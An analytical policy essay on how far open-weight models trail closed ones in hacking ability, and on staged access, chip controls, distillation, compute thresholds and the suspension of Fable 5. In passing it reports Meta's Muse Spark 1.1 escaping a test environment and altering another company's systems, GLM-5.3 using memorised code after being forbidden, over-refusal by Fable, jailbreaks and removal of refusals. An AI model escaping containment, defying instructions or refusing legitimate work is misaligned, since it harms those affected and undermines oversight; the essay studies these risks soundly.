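Glasswing's participants have an advantage only until attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. The best measurement of that period comes from the UK's AISI, which has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two open-weight models with older closed ones to measure how many months behind the open-weight models were.

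AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. AISI judged that 18 need a technical background but little security experience, 25 need one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The second kind of test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers in four sections. An attacker must complete 32 steps in order, starting from a foothold inside the network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. AISI also used other simulated networks, and the results were broadly consistent.

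| Open-weight model | Closed models it matched on the 70 tasks | Lag | Result on the 32-step attack | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Got as far as Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

From these results, AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range excludes DeepSeek's result on the network, where the model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even when it was released. The shorter lag therefore applies to the best open model available at any given time, which is the one a determined attacker would choose.

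*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports AISI's lower figure. It also found that the model's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was about six months behind overall but only four in hacking.

Open models were also cheaper to run, which lets an attacker make many more attempts on the same budget. A full attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI did not run the open models through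 their developers.

As in AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the scores may slightly understate their ability. Safeguards hardly interfered; when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

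A more serious limitation is that the newest closed models in the comparison dated from February. Two months later, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its results could not predict how soon open models would match them.

An early indication comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI tested together in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* compares its scores with those of other models.

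| | Average score on ExploitBench | Average steps completed out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US closed models | 76.2% | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 11 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had already completed it six times in May. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the table overstates the difference for a criminal, who could use all of K3's ability but would have to get past those safeguards to use the closed models.

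The Decoder offers a plausible explanation for K3's weakness at hacking. A US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, few of them would have covered advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such answers. Safeguards on the public version would then slow competitors as well as attackers and lengthen the defenders' lead. However, the next model from Z.ai suggested that a company can make up for the missing answers by letting its model practise hacking.

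### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, but Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 more post-training, with longer and more varied tasks that included finding security flaws. Z.ai reports that the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai wanted the model to be better at finding flaws but did not intend to double its skill at exploiting them.

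Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming known flaws. Mythos 5 was still clearly better at building attacks. It scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, and in a timed test it completed 247 attack-building tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 completed 130.

Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to finish its safety tests and strengthen the safeguards, and it planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. But according to Axios, the company acknowledged that it would have no control over the weights once they were public. After those two weeks, the verification requirement would therefore affect only people who chose the hosted version.

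The company also argued that publication would help defenders. It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 were critical or high in severity. It objected to leaving advanced defensive tools with a few closed-model companies, and started a programme called Open Source Shield to check selected open-source projects for flaws.

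CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable at hacking. Twelve days later, Anthropic published the comparison that started the main dispute. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test of 100 tasks from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero on that test.

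These figures are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7% on ExploitBench. Chance could easily produce that difference, as well as the difference between 4 tasks and 6. The tests therefore can't show that Mythos Preview was better, but they show that both models were far ahead of the previous generation on these tasks. Z.ai's 54.4% looks much higher than 12.2% because it is the benchmark's average score, which includes partial progress.

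In a less formal trial, an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200.

Testers outside Anthropic have since supported the main finding. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found in October that the model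 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

Irregular also found that scores for finding flaws may partly reflect memory. It hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code, and in separate tests it kept doing so after the researchers forbade it. Comparing the altered code with a remembered original is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Closed models do this too, so comparisons between models may still be fair, but all of them could do worse on a company's private software.

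### Different skills, different lags

On the exploit tests, the open models caught up with Mythos Preview in under five months. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI and places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that would be January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

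Both estimates can be right because hacking combines several skills. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 partly on security tasks, and the model did well at finding flaws and fairly well at exploiting them. A company-wide attack also requires hours of planning and recovering from mistakes, and the 32-step test suggests that open models are furthest behind at this. A bank worried about intruders moving through its network may therefore have more time to prepare than a browser maker.

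The gap between the next pair of models was about as short. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and AISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, to be comparable, this time on whole network attacks. That is a gap of four or five months. A defender planning now should probably count on about five months and not rely on having longer.

### Lambert's reply

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered Anthropic's warning on 6 October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued that the case for banning open models is weaker because the model's weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to it (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

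Lambert acknowledges the danger. He conceded in an earlier Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that an open model at the level of Mythos was a more complicated case than earlier scares about more hypothetical risks, such as biological weapons. The October observation is still a fair answer to anyone who predicted immediate disaster.

The absence of known attacks is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose that GLM-5.3 causes one additional serious attack every three months, and that investigators can trace 30% of such attacks to the model. In the 39 days or so between the release and Lambert's post, they would trace an average of 0.13 attacks, with about an 88% chance of tracing none. Attackers also need time to build new tools around a model and may stay hidden in a network for months. A year or two without traced attacks would be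 stronger evidence, particularly if investigators became better at recognising which model an attacker had used.

Anthropic's claim was also limited to what malicious users could now do, and did not forecast attacks. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that the same capabilities can help defenders. The Irregular and Japanese results strengthen Anthropic's claim, but they come from controlled tests, so they do not answer Lambert's question about real attacks.

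### The head start in days

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the start of Glasswing to 7 April. If Z.ai kept to its two-week schedule, GLM-5.3's weights became public around 28 August, 143 days after Glasswing began. Z.ai's delay accounted for about 14 of those days.

A flaw is fixed in time only if someone finds it, writes a repair and gets users to install it, all within 143 days. In the table's invented example, a Glasswing participant finds the flaw 30 days after the start. The other times are also invented, but they reflect how differently organisations update their software.

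| Where the flaw is | Days to write the repair | Days until most users install it | Total, with 30 days to find it | Compared with 143 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 30 | 7 | 67 | 76 days to spare |
| Company server | 60 | 60 | 150 | 7 days late |
| Hospital device | 120 | 365 | 515 | 372 days late |

A longer lead mostly helps the company server, in the middle row. With a lead of 200 days, roughly the lag on Epoch AI's index, the server would be safe with 50 days to spare. The hospital device would still be 315 days late, and the browser would be safe even with the shorter lead. Whether another two months of restriction are worthwhile therefore depends on how many important systems are like the server, safe only with the extra time.

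Flaws found late in the period get much less protection. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. If participants found 10,000 flaws at a steady rate over the 143 days and each repair took 90 days, only the roughly 3,700 found in the first 53 days would be repaired in time. If users took another 30 days to install the repairs, that number would fall to about 1,600. Starting defenders a month earlier or halving repair time would help as much as a considerably longer restriction.

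Repairs can also create danger, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was and makes anyone who has not installed it an easier target. Chmura expected attacks on known but unrepaired flaws to increase within months of Mythos. GLM-5.3 makes this more likely, since its ExploitBench result measures how well it builds attacks on known flaws. A hospital that can't update its devices could be worse off after Glasswing finds a flaw in them, unless someone isolates the devices from the rest of the network.

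jyn, in *a year to fix security*, a programmer's blog post from September, comes to a similar conclusion about priorities. AI can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, so the hard part that remains is getting the fixes into use. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, goes further. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on tightening security. As a description of the long run, this seems right. But a delay of five months can still be worth having for software that updates quickly, even if everyone eventually gets the model.

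The lead may also be shorter for ordinary crime than for sophisticated attacks. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most criminals back, so a model that helps moderately with many tasks could change their business more than one that excels at exploits. Criminals could also run it privately, without a company monitoring their use. If Saxe is right, the lead for many small businesses lasted only 70 days, from the start of Glasswing to Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June.

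### When defenders are refused

Staged access always leaves some defenders without access, and refusals can hurt them when they most need help. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July break-in, which another American company's agents had carried out. Hugging Face used an open model instead, which Axios identified as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

*When guardrails go wrong*, a commentary in The Batch, presents this as a clear example of open models making defence easier. The case does show that a safeguard can fail the people it should protect. But the attackers were an American developer's own closed models, so it provides little evidence about what happens when criminals also have the open model. An assessment of open weights has to count both the help they give defenders and the help they give criminals.

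Any assessment of a restriction should weigh the harm from refusals against the attacks prevented. In the invented example from earlier, restricting a model averted 0.5 successful attacks a year. If the restriction also left 40 organisations without a tool they needed, and each became 2 percentage points more likely to suffer a serious breach that year, it would cause an average of 0.8 breaches. That would do more harm than good if the breaches and attacks were equally serious. With only 10 such organisations, the restriction would cause 0.2 breaches and do more good than harm. These numbers are hard to estimate, but a developer knows how many applicants it turned away and how often its filters blocked security questions, and it could publish both figures.

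Developers could reduce the harm without opening the model to everyone. Investigators mostly need to read records of an attack and understand malicious code. This is less dangerous than writing new exploits for live targets, so filters could treat the two differently. Developers could also let national cybersecurity agencies or industry bodies approve their members in advance. Small open-source projects would benefit most, since a volunteer who maintains important software may have no company registration to show.

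Approved defenders can still lose access when they need it, as the June 2026 order suspending Fable 5 showed. An organisation that depends on a restricted model for its security would be wise to keep an open model installed and tested, even if it is several months behind.

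## Limiting who can build or obtain powerful models

Staged access gives defenders about five months before other developers catch up. To extend this lead, a government has to slow those developers down or keep them from obtaining the leading models. It can limit the chips they train on, stop them from collecting a rival model's answers to train on, regulate large training runs, require companies to secure their model weights, or restrict who may use a model.

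### Export controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Developers need tens of thousands of these chips to train and run leading models, and chips can't be copied as files can. The rules have changed often since. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limit, and the government tightened the limit in 2023. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's much stronger H200 chip in return for a quarter of the revenue.

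The chip shortage does seem to hinder Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve their users and train their next models at the same time. But it is hard to say how much of these companies' present lag is due to the controls.

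DeepSeek also showed how much a developer can do with slower chips. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The company estimated that the training cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

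This does not prove that the controls failed, although many people took it that way. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with 50 times as many chips can use them too. Efficiency gains also let developers build a more capable model with the same number of chips each year. Chip controls may therefore keep Chinese developers behind American ones, but they can only delay when a Chinese developer reaches a particular dangerous capability.

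Smuggling offsets part of the chip shortage. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips and three weeks on 140,000. These totals overstate what any single developer can do, because the chips go to many buyers and a large training run needs them in one place. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which the original rules did not prohibit.

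The controls may have encouraged the release of open weights. A start-up that cannot get enough chips to serve its users can still publish the weights and let others run the model, and Webster adds that open release helps it attract investors and staff. If the chip shortage is a large part of why start-ups release weights, a restriction on building models has made finished models easier to obtain.

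Chip controls affect companies that train large models much more than people who misuse them. Webster estimates that running the strongest open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, but an attacker can rent a small share of that hardware. Successfully attacking a simulated network with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The controls can delay the next open model but do almost nothing to restrict those already published.

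### Action against distillation

A developer with few chips can save some of the work by training on a stronger model's answers. Doing this on a large scale takes millions of answers, and a Chinese company that American developers refuse to serve has to hide its identity to get them.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had done this to Claude. According to Reuters, which saw the letter, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might send, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot individually. In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of a similar campaign with more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges.

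Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who described distillation as a widely used way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". China's commerce ministry responded to a later accusation, against Moonshot. According to the summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry said that Chinese companies had not distilled American models and that distillation was widespread in both countries anyway.

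Anthropic acknowledges that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. It objects to competitors distilling its models without permission, and warns that the copies lack the original's safeguards. The objection about permission is a little awkward because, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The safety argument does not depend on ownership, but Claude's filters weaken it by blocking many of the most dangerous answers before a competitor can collect them.

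The US government has since taken Anthropic's side. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, the four that Anthropic had named plus Z.ai and StepFun. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that the companies sent requests through resellers that strip out identifying details, automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one, and asked models to narrate the hidden reasoning behind answers they had already given. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, and pointed out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. They were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the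 campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's development in AI.

The law offers little help so far. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, points out that US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. An April memo by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, planned mostly cooperative measures, which Security Management lists as sharing information about attempts, helping companies to coordinate, and developing best practices. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

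Developers therefore have to catch distillers themselves, which affects honest customers. The three agencies suggested that providers could quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones. (Only the 25,000 is a real figure.) The detector would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 50,000 ordinary customers, who would get worse answers without knowing why. Asking flagged customers to prove their identity would be fairer, because honest customers could then clear their names.

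Even a very good detector may let through enough exchanges to train a competing model. Blocking 99% of the exchanges in the Alibaba case would have left 288,000, and researchers have made capable models from as few as 1,000 well-chosen examples, though they started with models that were already strong. Action against distillation probably slows competitors and makes their models more expensive. The delay helps defenders who need time, but the action doesn't affect a criminal who downloads the finished model.

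### Rules triggered by training compute

Some laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same number. A threshold like this is practical because the developer can estimate the figure before training begins, nobody has to agree on a test of dangerousness, and small developers know that the rule doesn't apply to them.

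The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 persuaded many people that China had nearly caught up, yet its training compute was about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

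Fixed thresholds also become less useful as training methods improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, training a model to the same ability will take about one-sixth as much computing each year as it did the year before. The costs in this table are invented and assume a constant price per operation.

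| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Compared with the EU threshold | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10 times | $100 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 times | $17 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.28 times | $2.8 million |

In about 15 months, a model below the European threshold would be as capable as a model at the American threshold today. Lawmakers could lower the threshold sixfold every year to keep up, but they would soon regulate developers who spend less than $3 million, including some universities. Whether that is reasonable depends on how dangerous the models' abilities are, and counting training operations doesn't measure that.

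In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule that applied only above that number would have missed them. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator would need the developer's own records to enforce such a rule reliably.

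Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers also use chips to try out many ideas before the final training run. Limiting a company's total supply of chips may therefore slow it down even when limiting single runs would not.

A threshold works best as a simple first screen that requires developers to test any model above it. Models below it should face a second trigger, such as a high score on a hacking test, and the regulator should be able to add individual models, as the European Commission can. These additions would catch a model like GLM-5.3, which became much more dangerous through post-training, without a new base model.

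### Protecting weights from theft

Restrictions on chips and customers matter little if somebody can steal the finished weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to do so, from breaking into servers to bribing an employee. It also defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand attacks by the most capable states.

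One of the better defences against theft of a model is to limit how fast data can leave the protected servers, because the model's files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in 33 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabyte a second. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second, the copy takes 23 days, which gives the security team a chance to notice. The limit would hardly affect customers, because a page of text is only a few kilobytes. The limit would not stop an employee who can carry out a hard drive, so the company also has to restrict who can enter the building and reach the files.

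Attackers often need only stolen access to a model, not its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an API key, the code that lets a customer's software use a model, and attacked other organisations with it for about three weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had got into Mythos. The developer can cancel a stolen key once it notices the theft, which it can never do with stolen weights.

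The case for weight security is stronger than for the other measures here, because it directly restricts thieves and barely affects legitimate users. Its main drawback is that the developer's own researchers have to work with tighter permissions. But it only protects models that their developers intend to keep closed.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can also treat the use of a model as an export. The United States did so in June 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

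Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the US government, Britain's AISI and private organisations had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic said none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks.

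Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the order required a licence to export the models to any foreign person.

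The order did not apply to American customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. The programmer Simon Willison had a script send Fable a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop answering. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records the first failure at 9:59 that evening, less than five hours after the order arrived. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that they might be using the models without realising it, because a sales or programming tool can send requests to whichever model is newest.

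Anthropic complied but objected that the flaws were minor and that other models could find them too. In its later tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws, and every model it tried reproduced the one exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and most of the public detail about the technique comes from the company.

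The government backed down in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were already known. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to Glasswing's other American and foreign partners.

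By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

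Users soon complained that Fable had got worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions refusals to answer basic biology questions and tighter limits on coding. Anthropic had warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless programming requests, and promised to improve it. The biology complaints are harder to connect to the order, since the jailbreak concerned software. Other subscribers objected to paying extra once they had used half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and Anthropic extended their full access to 12 July.

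The strongest defence of the order is that officials had heard of a way to bypass the safeguards on a very capable hacking model and did not yet know how serious it was. Suspending a closed model for a few days is a reasonable response because it is easy to reverse. But nationality was a poor way to decide who lost access. The order's terms did not cover American criminals, and foreign criminals could have used Kimi K2.7, which the order did not restrict. It reliably stopped only law-abiding customers and the company's foreign staff, including any who worked on safeguards. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel had already warned in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) that export rules against biological weapons might be increasing the risk they were meant to reduce.

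The suspension has also affected later releases. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to let the government preview its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. It also argues that other countries now have a strong reason to build their own models or find less restrictive suppliers. If they do, the United States will have less influence over the safeguards on the models they use.

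### How current rules treat open models

An order like the one in June cannot work on published weights, because the developer cannot cut off access to them. The Biden administration took this into account in January 2025, when it introduced controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration dropped the whole scheme that May. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

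Critics doubt that controls on open models would achieve much, even if imposed before publication. One objection, published in Just Security, is that developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Another, from a separate Just Security article, is that without American open models, universities and smaller countries would build on Chinese ones. A third, in Tech Policy Press, is that developers might move to places with looser rules, where governments would see less of what they do. These objections are persuasive against a general ban but weaker against withholding one exceptionally dangerous model, since nearly all users could keep using others.

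The EU AI Act takes a middle course. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. The Act waives this requirement for models that anyone may freely use, change and share, provided that the weights and architecture are public. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The waiver ends when a model poses systemic risk, and the developer must then test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft does little when anyone can download the weights. A model like DeepSeek V3 would keep the waiver by default because it was trained with less compute than the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission can fine a company that does business in Europe, but it can't recall weights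 that people have already downloaded.

The American system is more lenient towards open models. The Trump administration reviews advanced models before release under an officially voluntary programme. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would apparently exempt it from review.

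MacCarthy would require testing for both open and closed models and ban those that fail. He rejects the objection that only law-abiding users would obey such a ban. He argues that people would need a website like Hugging Face or a cloud company like Amazon to get a banned model, and that US law can reach both. He compares this to bans on guns and on child abuse images, which governments keep even though some people break them.

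The comparison with abuse images is the better of the two, because those are also files that people can copy without limit. Bans on them make casual access harder and give the police a reason to act, but they don't stop determined offenders. A ban on a dangerous model would probably keep it out of ordinary products and away from unskilled troublemakers, but a state-backed group could still download it once from a foreign server and keep it. MacCarthy himself regards places beyond the reach of US law as the real enforcement problem. Mandatory testing would do more good, because it would stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model.

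| Rules | What they require of open models | Whom they can bind | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reduced duties, or full duties if there is systemic risk | Developers that offer models in Europe | Capable models below the threshold; anyone with a copy |
| US voluntary review | Reportedly nothing | Developers of leading closed models | Open-weight developers |
| Chinese policy | No settled limit on publishing weights | Chinese developers, before they publish | Foreign developers; anyone with a copy |
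| Proposed mandatory testing | The same tests as closed models | Developers, websites and cloud companies within the country's reach | Foreign hosts; anyone with a copy |

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so China's government is best placed to stop a dangerous release. Webster thinks it has not yet decided when it would do so. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which many observers took as an endorsement of open weights. But he also called for security and "controllability", and for better protection against loss of control. Webster concludes that officials considered the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because the government could have stopped their release and did not.

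Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Chinese leaders' minds, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to change them. Foreign governments could try to influence the decision before such attacks happen. MacCarthy suggests making safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give China a reason to cooperate. He hoped that talks on AI safety due to begin in September would be a start. Lawfare has published the view that denying rivals access to the best models does not keep the United States ahead. The American and Chinese governments can disagree about that and still share an interest in preventing the online release of a model that makes it easier to build biological weapons.
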